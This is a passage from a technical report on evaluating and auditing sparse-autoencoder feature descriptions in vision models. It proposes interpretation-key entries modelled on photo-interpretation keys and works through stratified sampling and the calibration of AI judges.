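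The monosemanticity score hardly changed across the three SAEs. Another score, which measures how well features predict labelled attributes, hardly changed on bird photographs but fell on everyday scenes. A third score, which measures whether images that are neighbours in the original model are still neighbours in the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

This helps explain the disagreements that Chiaburu and colleagues found. If the monosemanticity score can't distinguish a trained SAE from a random one, there is no reason to expect a good score to agree with it. Klotz and colleagues note that the monosemanticity score's inventors meant it for single features, while their own study averaged it over a whole SAE. But Chiaburu and colleagues had averaged it too.

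Only the two measures that Klotz and colleagues devised fell clearly in every comparison. Neither uses written descriptions. The first compares features with existing human labels for images. These labels cover 312 bird attributes, such as "striped breast", and 80 kinds of everyday object. For each label, the measure finds the feature whose activity best matches it and calculates that feature's F1 score.

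One feature may cover only part of a label. If one feature responds to horses in fields and another to horses at races, neither fits "horse" well. The method can therefore combine up to three features and count the group as active if any member is. It picks the feature that fits best, sets aside the labelled images that feature covers, and looks for another that fits the rest. It stops when F1 no longer improves. The groups consistently fitted the labels better than single features.

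As Klotz and colleagues increased the untrained SAE's size from 128 to 4,096 features, its matching score rose steadily because there were more random features that could match by chance. Running many significance tests and reporting the best result creates the same problem. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the untrained score from the trained one at each size. Without this correction, a large SAE could appear to have learned more than a small one just because it had more features to choose from.

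### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can fit a label well for the wrong reason. Klotz and colleagues found one that matched "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most strongly all showed tennis, and one of them had no visible ball. The feature may have responded to tennis in general. More photographs of tennis matches wouldn't show whether it did, because balls and courts usually appear together.

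Their second measure uses pairs of images meant to differ in only one respect. An image editor changed one attribute of a bird, such as making a solid breast spotted, while keeping the same bird, pose and background. In everyday scenes, the editor removed one kind of object. After checking, the researchers had 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs.

The score shows whether the matched features switch on or off as they should. Suppose 100 birds change from solid to spotted. The features matched to "spotted" switch on in 40 pairs and off in 5, a net change of +0.35. The features matched to "solid" switch off in 30 pairs and on in 10, a net change of −0.20. The score is the first change minus the second, or 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55. A perfect score is 2 for the birds, and 1 for the scenes because nothing is added to them. The score was close to zero with the untrained SAE and with random activations.

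Features that fitted the labels well did not always respond correctly to the edits. On birds, the two measures mostly agreed, except that in one common type of SAE the fit to the labels improved as the number of features grew to 2,048, while the response to edits peaked early and then dropped sharply. On everyday scenes, the two measures were almost uncorrelated when the researchers matched groups of features, and negatively correlated when they matched single features. So even a score that passes the label tests can't replace an experiment on the images.

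Some of the edits are also faulty. The researchers trained a classifier to flag suspicious pairs, then inspected the flagged pairs by eye. They also inspected every everyday-scene pair that the classifier had passed and rejected 36% of them, mostly because part of the object was still there. For the bird pairs that the classifier had passed, they did a blind check of a sample of 150 and rejected about 11%, so roughly one bird pair in ten may be faulty.

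Klotz and colleagues also checked features matched to attributes that the editor was supposed to leave alone. These switched on or off in 12% of cases for the scenes and 21% for the birds. They consider these rates low, but 21% seems high for a test that depends on changing one thing at a time. The main score doesn't include these unwanted changes, because it counts only the features matched to attributes that the editor meant to add or remove.

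Human labels also limit the method. It can't assess a feature nobody has a label for, and some labels are wrong or oddly specific. For the label "orange upperparts", three of the four images that activated the feature most strongly showed birds that were orange underneath, so the method counted them as errors even though the feature had apparently responded to the colour. A written description could have used "orange plumage" instead.

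A tester could adapt both ideas to written descriptions, though Klotz and colleagues did not try this. The tester could add or remove whatever the description names and see whether the activation changes, as MAIA and LINE already do for some images. The tester could also have the describer write descriptions for an untrained SAE's features and score them the same way. If "curly coats" scored 0.40 for a trained feature and descriptions of the untrained SAE's features averaged 0.35, the 0.40 would be very weak evidence that the model had learned anything about coats.

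## What would an interpretation key for model features contain?

A score can show that "curly coats" is a poor description, but it doesn't help anyone apply the phrase to a new image. Photo interpreters had the same difficulty with names such as "nipa palm", so they made keys. The *Report of Commission VII* defines an item key as one that covers a single object or condition, and a subject key as a collection of item keys on related objects.

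An item key for a model feature could follow the same plan. The version below is a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, several only on language models, but nobody has tested them together.

### A proposed entry

The table below shows what a full entry might look like, using an invented feature and invented numbers. The usual one-line description of this feature would be "Curly coats".

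| Part | Entry for feature 4182 |
|---|---|
| Rule | An image fits if it shows a living animal with hair or wool in tight curls, and the viewer can make out single curls. Human hair, clothing and wavy fur don't count. |
| Examples | Activations run from 0 to 10, and "active" means above 2. 9.1: the flank of a curly-coated retriever. 6.4: a sheep from the side. 3.0: a poodle across a room. A coloured overlay marks the active region, which is the curls in each case. |
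| Near misses | 0.3: a smooth-haired retriever in the same pose on the same lawn. 0.9: a collie with wavy fur. 0.1: a sheepskin rug. |
| Easily confused with | Feature 911, active on wavy fur. Sign: the hair forms rings for 4182 but runs in parallel strands for 911. Feature 7050, active on looped wool fabric. Sign: no animal. |
| Known errors | Describers write "poodle", because most of the top images show poodles. Judges count people with curly hair. The feature is inactive on most lambs, which activate feature 2216 instead. |
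| Source | Vision model version 2.1, layer 18, SAE run 3. Probing dataset of 50,000 everyday photographs, with no drawings, medical scans or aerial views. Last check: December 2026. |

Suppose that two judges have to decide whether three new images fit, first with the one-line description and then with the entry.

| New image | Activation | One line: judge A | One line: judge B | Entry: judge A | Entry: judge B |
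|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child in a curly fleece coat | 0.2 (inactive) | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Spaniel with wavy ears | 0.8 (inactive) | Doesn't fit | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Sheep on a distant hillside | 3.4 (active) | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

With the one-line description, judge A thinks "coats" includes clothing and judge B thinks "curly" includes waves, so they agree only about the sheep. With the entry, they agree about all three images, because the rule excludes clothing and the spaniel's ears look like the collie's fur. But both judges now reject the sheep, even though the feature is active on that image, because they can't make out single curls at that distance.

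The judges agree with each other more often when they use the entry than when they use "curly coats", but they give four right answers out of six either way. Both mistakes with the entry come from its clause about single curls, so a reviewer can rewrite that clause and test the new version on fresh images. The mistakes with "curly coats" came from two different personal interpretations of the phrase, so it is less clear what to correct.

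### The rule

The best evidence for including a precise rule comes from research on language models. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-text descriptions of features with a small formal language. A rule can cover the exact word "color" alone, that word and variants such as "colors" and "coloring", or any word for a colour, such as "red". The free-text description "references to color" could mean any of these.

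The rules were about as accurate as free-text descriptions and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two free-text methods. In a user study, they helped people form accurate ideas of what features respond to. Rules for images would need different elements, because a picture has no exact words to match. The elements photo interpreters use, such as texture, shape and association, might be a good start, but this is untested.

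Some features need more than one rule. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that writes several descriptions per feature. The descriptions for one feature of the language model GPT-2 XL covered quantities, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. SIEVE can already do something similar for vision models. If feature 4182 also responded to car fronts, its entry would need a separate rule for them, with its own examples and near misses. A single rule broad enough for both would fit many images that don't activate the feature.

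Other features may have no rule that anyone can state. The instructions in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) require the describer to answer "Unable to produce descriptions" if the highlighted parts of the images show no meaningful pattern. A key should allow the same answer, since a describer that has to write a description will probably guess.

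### Examples with the active region marked

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested whether example images help a judge more than words do. They gave an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, some evidence about an SAE feature and then two images that looked alike to the vision model. The judge had to pick the image with the higher activation, so guessing would be right half the time. The test covered four image collections and two vision models, with 1,000 features and 5,000 pairs for each of the eight combinations. These are the results for bird photographs and the vision model DINOv3:

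| Evidence given to the judge | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One-sentence description | 62.8% |
| Top images | 66.3% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% |
| Both, plus images showing the effect of changing the feature | 74.8% |

Top images did better than the sentence in all eight combinations, by 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points. On 200 of the bird features, Gu and colleagues also compared images with a sentence the same model had written from them. The images were 0.5 points better when the evidence was top images alone and 5.8 points better when it included everything in the table, apparently because a single sentence can't convey all that the fuller evidence shows.

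Two standard scores did not reflect these differences. The first, which uses CLIP to measure how well a description matches the images, stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 whatever evidence the describer had seen. The second, based on overlap with the active region, showed no consistent improvement either, so someone relying on these scores would have concluded that the extra evidence didn't help.

This is good evidence for including images, although the judge was an AI model and people may use examples differently. The researchers used only examples with high and low activations, so the result doesn't show that examples from the middle of the range help. The reason to include those is the earlier finding that a description based on the images that activate a feature most strongly may not fit the far more numerous images that activate it less.

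Work on insects and spiders supports marking the active region. Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, used SAE features to find body parts worth describing. One feature was consistently active on wings and another on antennae. The researchers drew boxes around the active regions and used a vision-language model to describe what was inside them, producing 80,000 trait descriptions for 19,000 images.

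Three experts rated samples of 30 descriptions on a five-point scale. With three images per prompt, the average rating was 3.15 without boxes and 3.91 with them. For one spider, the model described the head, thorax, abdomen and legs when it had no boxes, but wrote "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented" when it had them.

The boxes made the descriptions more focused. But the experts rated descriptions of animals rather than predictions of a feature's activation, and the model without boxes had the broader task of describing the whole specimen.

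The marking style may matter too. In a smaller test by Gu and colleagues, the judge was right 70.6% of the time with a coloured overlay and 67.0% with an outline. They didn't report a version with no marking, so their study can't show how much marking adds to accuracy.

### Near misses

Adding low-activation images improved the judge's accuracy in all eight combinations, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. It also helped when the judge saw only a sentence. On the 200 bird features, accuracy rose from 62.9% with sentences based on top images alone to 67.3% with sentences based on both top and low-activation images. A describer should therefore see contrasting images even if the catalogue has room for only one line.

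However, these were simply the images with the lowest activations, not near misses. For feature 4182, they might have shown a bridge or a bowl of soup. A near miss, such as the smooth-haired retriever on the same lawn, should help a judge more, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

Gu and colleagues' test suggests a way to find near misses. They looked for pairs of images that the vision model represented more similarly than 99% of random pairs, but where the activation on one image was less than 15% of the activation on the other. The maker of an entry could run the same search and print the low-activation image from each pair. Edited pairs that differ in a single attribute, like those of Klotz and colleagues, would give a cleaner comparison. Either way, the maker would have to hold back some pairs to test the entry.

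### Features that are easy to confuse

Marking the active region can't distinguish two features that are active in the same place. Gu and colleagues found two features that responded to nearly the same parts of the same images, although one represented the presence of a pattern and the other its density. To tell them apart, they raised or lowered one feature inside the model and used a decoder to turn the result back into a picture.

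For one bird feature, the top- and low-activating images suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the tail's position or to flight. Increasing the feature's activation made the tail whiter. An entry in the key could therefore give "white tail feathers, in any pose" as the sign that distinguishes this feature from its neighbours.

Adding these pictures improved the judge's accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, but by less than two points each time. The method is also unreliable for single features. When the researchers ran the altered pictures through the model again, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time. Whoever makes an entry should check that the feature moved as intended before printing such a picture.

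A reviewer can see some problems only by reading two entries together. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that experts use to check automatic explanations of language-model features. One expert found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that was active only on "state". Each explanation was accurate on its own, but together they showed that the first feature seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", for no obvious reason.

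Klotz and colleagues warn of the same problem in vision models, where a general feature can miss cases that more specialised features cover. The lambs in the invented entry are an example. A concept such as "striped belly" can also be split between two features. A reader who doesn't know about the other feature may think the description is wrong to leave it out, or may not notice that anything is missing.

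The entry's maker could find candidates for this part by comparing the features' directions *d* from the SAE formula. Kim and colleagues did this to choose pairs for inspection. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same idea to make tests harder. Besides random text, its tests include passages on which the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. For feature 4182, the equivalent would be images of wavy fur. The description "curly or wavy fur" might pass a test on random images, few of which show fur, but fail a test that includes these images.

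Existing methods can find confusable features and test descriptions against them, but it is unknown whether a list of such features makes a judge more accurate.

### An error key for features

The Army's error keys had better support than its ordinary keys, which makes known errors an attractive part of the entry. Kim and colleagues have begun to classify such errors for language models. Besides features with good explanations, they distinguish four kinds of failure:

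| Failure | What goes wrong | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept with no clear boundary | Retrain the SAE |
| Noisy activation | The feature's examples have no coherent pattern | Filter the feature out, or retrain the SAE |
| Missed syntax | The explanation omits a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word | Rewrite the explanation |
| Missed context | The explanation omits a shared topic, domain or tone | Rewrite the explanation |

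This list is useful because it separates faults in the feature from faults in the description. If the feature has no coherent pattern, rewriting the description won't help. A version for vision features could keep the first two rows and replace the others with mistakes that vision researchers have already seen, such as naming the bird when the feature responds to the branch, or naming one breed when it responds to many.

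Three experts used the tool to label 16,384 features of one SAE. Each spent about two hours and made between 138 and 168 judgements, and a classifier extended these to the remaining features. Kim and colleagues then compared the results with reference labels for 233 features, which one of the team had settled with help from an AI model. They averaged the F1 scores for the five categories, so that rare failures counted as much as common ones.

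Automatic scores alone reached 0.36. The individual experts reached between 0.37 and 0.41, and all three together reached 0.62. The weak individual results came mostly from the classifier, since the experts' own judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65 and the classifier's only between 0.23 and 0.29. Under the automatic scores, 58% of the noisy features passed as well explained, which should worry overseers more than the scores' low average.

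The study measured how well people could sort failures. Nobody has tested whether warning people about common failures improves their judgement of model features, though the Army tested this for photographs.

One expert in these sessions read the summaries of the explanations before looking at the examples, and later reversed three judgements. The other two experts formed their own view first and did not have this problem. With three people this is only a hint, but it resembles the Army's findings on suggestion, so an entry should probably show the images before the rule. Kim and colleagues also propose a shared codebook, with example features for each category, to keep experts' judgements consistent, which would be very close to an interpretation key.

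### When must someone rewrite an entry?

An entry describes one feature of one SAE, trained on one version of a model. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) caution in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* that SAE features may be unstable from one training run to the next. The number 4182 also doesn't identify the same feature in another run, so a reader needs the details in the "Source" row to tell which feature the entry describes.

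The data used to interpret a feature matter as well. *Med-SegLens* (2026) interprets features of medical models in the context of a particular dataset, looking for parts of tumours in one set of brain scans and for healthy structures in another. The 1952 definitions included an "analogous area key", which interpreters made in a place they could reach and applied to similar places they couldn't. Applying the entry for 4182 to drawings would be the same kind of extrapolation, and the reader can see this from the "Source" row.

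Military keys went out of date when the equipment changed, and a key for model features could go out of date when the model is trained further. Järve and colleagues trained a small vision model for 300 passes through its data and followed its features across 12 layers. Features moved between layers mostly early in training, and those in deeper layers settled sooner and more firmly. An entry written near the end of training is therefore less likely to go out of date during the rest of that training. But Järve and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further for a new purpose, so their results don't show whether an entry would still be accurate afterward.

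They checked by running the old SAE on the new version of the model and measuring whether the feature still ranked the images in the same order. They also trained a new SAE and looked for its feature with the most similar ranking. The first test can fail because the model now represents the same thing in a different direction, and the second can fail because one of the SAEs never learned the feature, so they used the higher of the two scores.

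The maker of a key could run both tests after every update. If the old SAE still gives nearly the same ranking, the entry can stay, with a new date. If only the new SAE has a match, the entry needs a new number and fresh examples. If neither test finds the feature, the entry should be removed. No research has yet established how similar the rankings must be. Järve and colleagues also note that many tied zeros can distort this kind of comparison, and most SAE features are zero on most images.

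A feature's effect on the output can change a great deal during further training. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* tested the effect of removing the same ten features from the language part of PaliGemma 2, a model that answers questions about images, before and after additional training on instructions. Removing the feature for "right side of" lowered accuracy on related questions by 2 points before the additional training and by 31 after it. The average drop across the ten features rose from about 3 points to 12. If an entry describes what a feature does to the output, that description therefore needs a new experiment after each round of training, even if the rule still fits.

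### Which features merit an entry?

Writing an entry for every feature could be expensive because models can have millions of them, but computing time is the smaller problem. The system that Pahuja and colleagues built wrote about 209 descriptions an hour on each graphics processor, so 100 processors could write a million in two days. A full entry might take ten times as long, which a large developer could still afford.

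Human checking takes much longer. The 233 reference labels in the study by Kim and colleagues took about eight hours, or two minutes each. At that rate, a million features would take one person about 17 working years, and checking a full entry would surely take longer than assigning a label. The objection is right about complete catalogues, but nobody needs the full set, as Bigelow said of photo interpretation keys.

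The key should first cover features that affect something an overseer cares about. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* began with about 416,000 features of PaliGemma 2 and narrowed them to about 1,400 candidates for spatial reasoning. At two minutes each, one person could do a first check of all the candidates in about 47 hours. Removing the leading candidates lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 12 points on average but hardly affected accuracy on general questions about images. Removing random features lowered spatial accuracy by half a point. A full entry for every feature would be realistic for the classifiers of Stammer and colleagues, which use a few dozen features each.

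For many other features, a note that the feature has no known pattern would be enough. This applies to any feature that belongs in the DECODE study's "noisy activation" category. Between 43% and 46% of the study's features were placed there, but most of those labels came from the unreliable classifier, so the true share is uncertain.

Features with obvious meanings also gain little from a full entry. On everyday ImageNet images, the judge in the study by Gu and colleagues was right 74.1% of the time when given one sentence about a DINOv3 feature and 76.2% when given all the evidence. For the bird features, the full evidence raised accuracy from 62.8% to 74.8%. Full entries therefore seem most useful where a model makes fine distinctions, such as between species, car models or perhaps kinds of tissue.

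Choosing features by their known effects has a serious weakness, because a feature that matters only in untested situations will look unimportant, and nobody will check its one-line description.

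## How could a whole catalogue of feature descriptions be audited?

Checking a random sample of the one-line descriptions in a large catalogue can show roughly how many are right, including those of features that looked unimportant, since nobody will check them all. Mapmakers already work this way, with a sampling design, a response design and an analysis, and an auditor could do the same for feature descriptions. The procedure below is a proposal. Researchers have used parts of it, but they have not combined them in any of the published catalogues discussed later in this section.

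### Choosing the features

The auditor first has to decide which features to count, because some features of an SAE never activate and the describer may have skipped others. Suppose 12,500 features ever activate, 10,000 of them have descriptions, and 61.5% of those descriptions are right. Then only 6,150 of the 12,500 features, or 49%, have a right description. The 61.5% is useful for judging an existing description, and the 49% for judging how much of the model the catalogue explains.

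The auditor then divides the features into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. It is sensible to group features by how often they fire, because this varies so much. For example, the medical SAEs of Wesp and colleagues have four levels, from coarse to fine. A typical feature in the coarsest level was active on about 40,000 images for one vision model and 17,000 for the other. In the finest level, the figures were about 1,200 and 152.

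The auditor should choose the sample of features before anyone reads the descriptions, and should keep every feature in it. Replacing features because their images make no sense would remove the descriptions most likely to be wrong.

### Deciding whether a description is right

The auditor also has to decide first what counts as a "right" description. The rule might require at least 70% for both user's accuracy and producer's accuracy. That cutoff is arbitrary, and a stricter one would lower every result, so the auditor should publish both scores for each sampled feature to let readers apply a different cutoff.

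If the auditor uses too few test images, some descriptions will pass or fail by chance. Suppose the auditor tests each description on 20 fitting images and passes it if at least 14 activate the feature. A description will still pass a quarter of the time if only 60% of all fitting images activate the feature, and it will fail about 9% of the time if 80% do. If many descriptions are just below the cutoff, the catalogue will look better than it is.

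The judges should be people or systems that did not write the descriptions. They should see a description and a shuffled set of images, but not the activations, which could sway them as intelligence reports swayed Army interpreters. The auditor could also include some descriptions that belong to other features and treat a judge who often accepts them as too lenient.

Human judging can be cheap if raters see a well-chosen sample of images. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (also known as *Beyond Top Activations*), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that having three raters check one description against every image in their dataset would cost about $600. They instead showed raters 90 images per description, favouring those that strongly activated the neuron and that SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored as fitting the description. They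 then weighted each image to correct for its chance of selection. This method needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach a similar error.

The raters, who were crowd workers, gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 1% of images fit a description and two workers independently accept an image, the chance that it fits is only 31%:

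0.01 × 0.87² / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) = 0.31

Oikarinen and colleagues used this kind of calculation, known as Bayes' rule, to combine two ratings per image. The cost was 72 cents per description, so a sample of 300 would cost $216. Crowd workers may not be able to judge descriptions of tumours or bird species, though, and experts would cost much more.

The calculation needs a starting probability that an image fits the description. When the researchers took this probability from SigLIP instead of using 1% for every image, the best method's average correlation on one network rose from 0.15 to 0.24. That method had also used SigLIP to write its descriptions. It ranked first with the uniform 1% too, so SigLIP doesn't explain its lead, but auditors should avoid judging descriptions with the tools used to write them where possible.

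### A worked estimate

Suppose the 10,000 descriptions cover 1,000 features that fire often, 3,000 that fire sometimes and 6,000 that fire rarely. The auditor checks 100 from each group and finds that 90, 75 and 50 are right. The total is 215 out of 300, or 72%, but this figure describes only the sample, which heavily overrepresents frequent features.

The stratified estimate weights each group by its share of the catalogue:

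*p* = Σ *W*ₕ*p*ₕ

Here *W*ₕ is group *h*'s share of all the described features and *p*ₕ is the share of its sampled descriptions that are right. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another, is

SE = √( Σ *W*ₕ² *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / (*n*ₕ − 1) )

where *n*ₕ is the number of descriptions checked in the group.

| Group | Weight | Share right | Weight × share right | Contribution to SE² |
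|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires often | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.00001 |
| Fires sometimes | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.00017 |
| Fires rarely | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.00091 |
| **Whole catalogue** | **1.0** | | **0.615** | **0.00109** |

The estimate is 61.5%. The standard error is the square root of 0.00109, or 3.3 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 6.5 points either way. The true figure is therefore probably between 55% and 68%. (A correction for having checked a tenth of the frequent features would narrow the margin only to 6.4.)

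Most of the uncertainty comes from the rare features, because there are many of them and their descriptions are right only half the time. Splitting the same 300 checks into 20, 85 and 195 would reduce the margin to 5.2 points, but it would leave only 20 checks for the frequent features, too few to say much about them separately.

The formula fails when every sampled description in a group is right, because it then gives a zero margin of error. If all 100 sampled descriptions are right, 3% of the whole group could still be wrong, so the auditor needs a method designed for such cases.

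### Which figure does an overseer need?

The same 300 verdicts can give a much higher figure. Suppose the frequent features account for 70% of all activation in the model, the middle group for 25% and the rare features for 5%. With these shares as weights, the estimate is

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.84

or 84%, with a margin of about 4.7 points. Both 61.5% and 84% are correct, but they answer different questions.

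| Overseer's question | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| If I pick a description at random, how likely is it to be right? | 61.5% |
| How much of the model's usual activity do right descriptions cover? | About 84% |
| Can I rely on descriptions of rarely active features? | 50%, give or take 10 points |
| Are the descriptions of the 40 features in this classifier right? | None of these; check all 40 |

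A developer who publishes only the 84% figure could mislead readers. An overseer looking for unusual behaviour may depend on features that rarely fire, and half of the descriptions of those features are wrong.

The 84% figure also depends on the assumption that, within each group, features with right descriptions are about as active as the others. Suppose the features with wrong descriptions in the frequent group are its most active ones and produce half of its activation. Features with right descriptions would then account for 50% of the group's activation, not 90%, and the catalogue figure would fall to 56%. The auditor can avoid this assumption by weighting each sampled feature by its own total activation.

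If an overseer's screen lists every feature that is active on an image, weak or strong, the number of times each feature fires is a better weight than its total activation, because it better indicates how often the overseer will read a wrong description.

### Calibrating an AI judge

An AI judge could check all 10,000 descriptions, which would remove the sampling error but add the judge's own mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for them. They studied AI judges of chatbot answers, but the same formula works for any verdict of right or wrong. People check a subsample to find *q*₁, the share of right descriptions that the AI accepts, and *q*₀, the share of wrong ones that it rejects. If the AI accepts a share *a* of the catalogue, the corrected estimate is

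(*a* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Suppose the AI accepts 90% of right descriptions and rejects 70% of wrong ones. In the invented catalogue, it would accept 84% of the descriptions in the frequent group, where 90% are right. It would accept 75% in the middle group, which happens to be correct, and 60% in the rare group, where only 50% are right. So the AI would make the groups look more alike than they are. Over the whole catalogue it would accept 66.9%, and the correction would recover the true figure:

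(0.669 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.615

The correction adds uncertainty, because people have to estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ from a limited sample, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in them. Sometimes it would be better to use the human verdicts alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. For all seven, human verdicts alone gave a more precise estimate than the corrected AI scores based on the same number of human checks. On an easier benchmark, even a small model was accurate enough for the correction to help. Their analysis implies that a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of case has to be right at least 85% of the time before this correction can save any human work.

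Another method, PPI++, starts from the human result and uses the AI to adjust it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula that comes to this:

estimate = human result + λ × (AI result on the catalogue − AI result on the human-checked sample)

The auditor chooses λ, the weight given to the AI's judgments, to make the margin of error as small as possible. A λ of zero ignores the AI. Suppose people check 200 random descriptions and find 60% right, while the AI accepts 65% of the same 200 and 66.9% of the whole catalogue. The sample seems to have a slightly smaller share of good descriptions than the catalogue does. With a λ of 0.64, the estimate rises by 0.64 times the 1.9-point difference, from 60% to 61.2%.

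The table compares the 95% margins for the invented catalogue when people check 200 random descriptions and the AI checks all 10,000.

| Method | AI accepts 90% of right descriptions and rejects 70% of wrong ones | AI is 95% accurate on both |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts only | ±6.7 points | ±6.7 points |
| AI verdicts corrected with *q*₀ and *q*₁ | ±8.5 points | ±3.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.3 points | ±3.0 points |

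PPI++ is the better choice here, but only because the human-checked descriptions are a random sample of the catalogue. Lee and colleagues show that methods of this type become biased if the human-checked sample contains a different share of right answers than the full set. Their own correction still works if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

That condition makes it risky to reuse old human checks. Fiedler had AI judges mark two language models' answers to exam questions. He summarised each judge's quality as *J* = *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge's *J* was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In the worst case, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

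An auditor could easily make this mistake when comparing two describers, because a judge may miss more wrong descriptions when they are fluent and detailed. Differences between groups of features could also bias the estimate. Suppose half of the descriptions of rare features are right, and the AI rejects only 50% of the wrong ones, but the auditor uses the 70% rejection rate measured on other features. The AI would accept 70% of the rare group's descriptions, and the auditor's "corrected" estimate would be that 67% are right.

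Fiedler recommends reporting *J* with an interval for each model being compared, along with the difference between the models' *J* values. For a catalogue, the auditor would report *J* for each describer and each group of features. Lee and colleagues treat human verdicts as the truth, but if the raters are wrong 13% of the time, the auditor would be calibrating the AI against verdicts that contain those errors.

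### Few real images and many synthetic ones

Rare features are also hard to audit. A feature active on one image in 10,000 will be active on only about five images in a probing dataset of 50,000. An image generator can produce hundreds more that fit the description, but they may differ from real images in ways nobody notices.

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use such images while limiting the errors they can cause. The method runs the same statistical test three times: on the real images at the usual error limit, on the real images at a slightly looser limit, and on the real and synthetic images together at the usual limit. It accepts the claim if the first test passes or if the second and third both pass. The chance of accepting a false claim can't exceed the looser limit, however bad the synthetic images are.

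They tried this on an attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of an image, in a version of CLIP. Earlier research had found that this head responded to animals. With limits of 10% and 15% and few real images, the combined method detected the response more often than the method that used only real images. With 45 or more real images, both methods detected it almost every time.

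The researchers then compared two groups of images that contained no animals, so any difference the test found would be a false alarm. A test that used only synthetic images gave false alarms very often, because the generated groups differed in ways the real ones did not. The combined method kept false alarms within its limit. In another experiment, generated pictures of Siberian huskies looked realistic but were poor statistical substitutes for photographs, so an auditor can't judge by eye whether synthetic images are good substitutes for real ones.

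The attention head experiment also shows that such a test may establish little. All its "animal" images showed dogs of three breeds, and the comparison images showed lighters, tennis balls and a kind of fungus, so a head that responded only to dogs would have passed just as easily. The statistical guarantee covers only the claim that the head responds more to one set of images than to the other. To check whether "animals" is the right description, an auditor would still need varied images of animals, and images of things that resemble animals but aren't.

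The method is therefore most useful for individual rare features. It doesn't estimate what share of a catalogue's descriptions are correct, and its error limit applies to each test separately. Bashari and colleagues also give a version for many tests at once, which limits the chance of accepting any false claim but usually misses more true ones.

### What published catalogues report

Studies published in 2025 and 2026 mostly check features that the researchers selected. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) judged features by their top images and concluded that the features captured meaningful visual concepts. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found by eye that several features matched recognisable parts of aircraft, then tested a selected subset by blurring parts of the images and suppressing the features. These are reasonable ways to show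 that good features exist, but they don't show how common such features are.

Four other studies scored written descriptions:

| Study | Features checked | How the researchers chose them | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wesp and colleagues | 100 of 8,192 for each vision model | Most consistent top images | The AI model that wrote the descriptions |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | Up to 200 per SAE | Filtered for relevance | The language model that wrote the descriptions |
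| *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* | Features linked to particular tasks | By the study's own selection method | An AI model, with a light review by hand |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 100 neurons for each vision model | At random | Two crowd workers per image |

Only the crowdsourced study supports an estimate for a whole layer. It reports each method's average correlation with a standard error, which shows that some differences between methods are small. On ResNet-50, with the neutral starting probability, the best two methods scored 0.178 and 0.158, with standard errors of 0.011 and 0.013. An overseer would also want to know what share of descriptions met a fixed standard, which an average correlation can't show. The study covered neurons rather than SAE features, in one late layer of each of two models.

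The result for the medical catalogue is much harder to generalise. The judge ranked the right description first for 83 of 100 features, but nobody checked the other 8,092. On that evidence alone, the share of the full catalogue that would pass the same test could be anywhere from 1% to almost 100%. A random sample of 100 would have taken no more work and narrowed the range to about 20 percentage points or less. Wesp and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and call for expert evaluation.

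They also left a useful baseline out of this test. Elsewhere in the study, they trained SAEs on a vision model with random weights but did not describe the features because they lacked meaningful structure. If the judge had also matched many descriptions of those features, 83 out of 100 would look less impressive.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* gives each description an F1 score from a separate classification task and shows an example that scored 0.8. It presents the descriptions as a qualitative check and reports no accuracy for the whole set.

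An auditor who silently dropped images on which a feature is inactive would also hide false claims, since a description can be wrong by predicting activity where there is none. In their user survey, Chiaburu and colleagues left six of the 20 images out of the main comparison because the feature was inactive everywhere on them, which makes a correlation impossible to calculate. They reported the exclusion and analysed the six separately. The language model correctly identified four of them as inactive.

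### What an audit report should disclose

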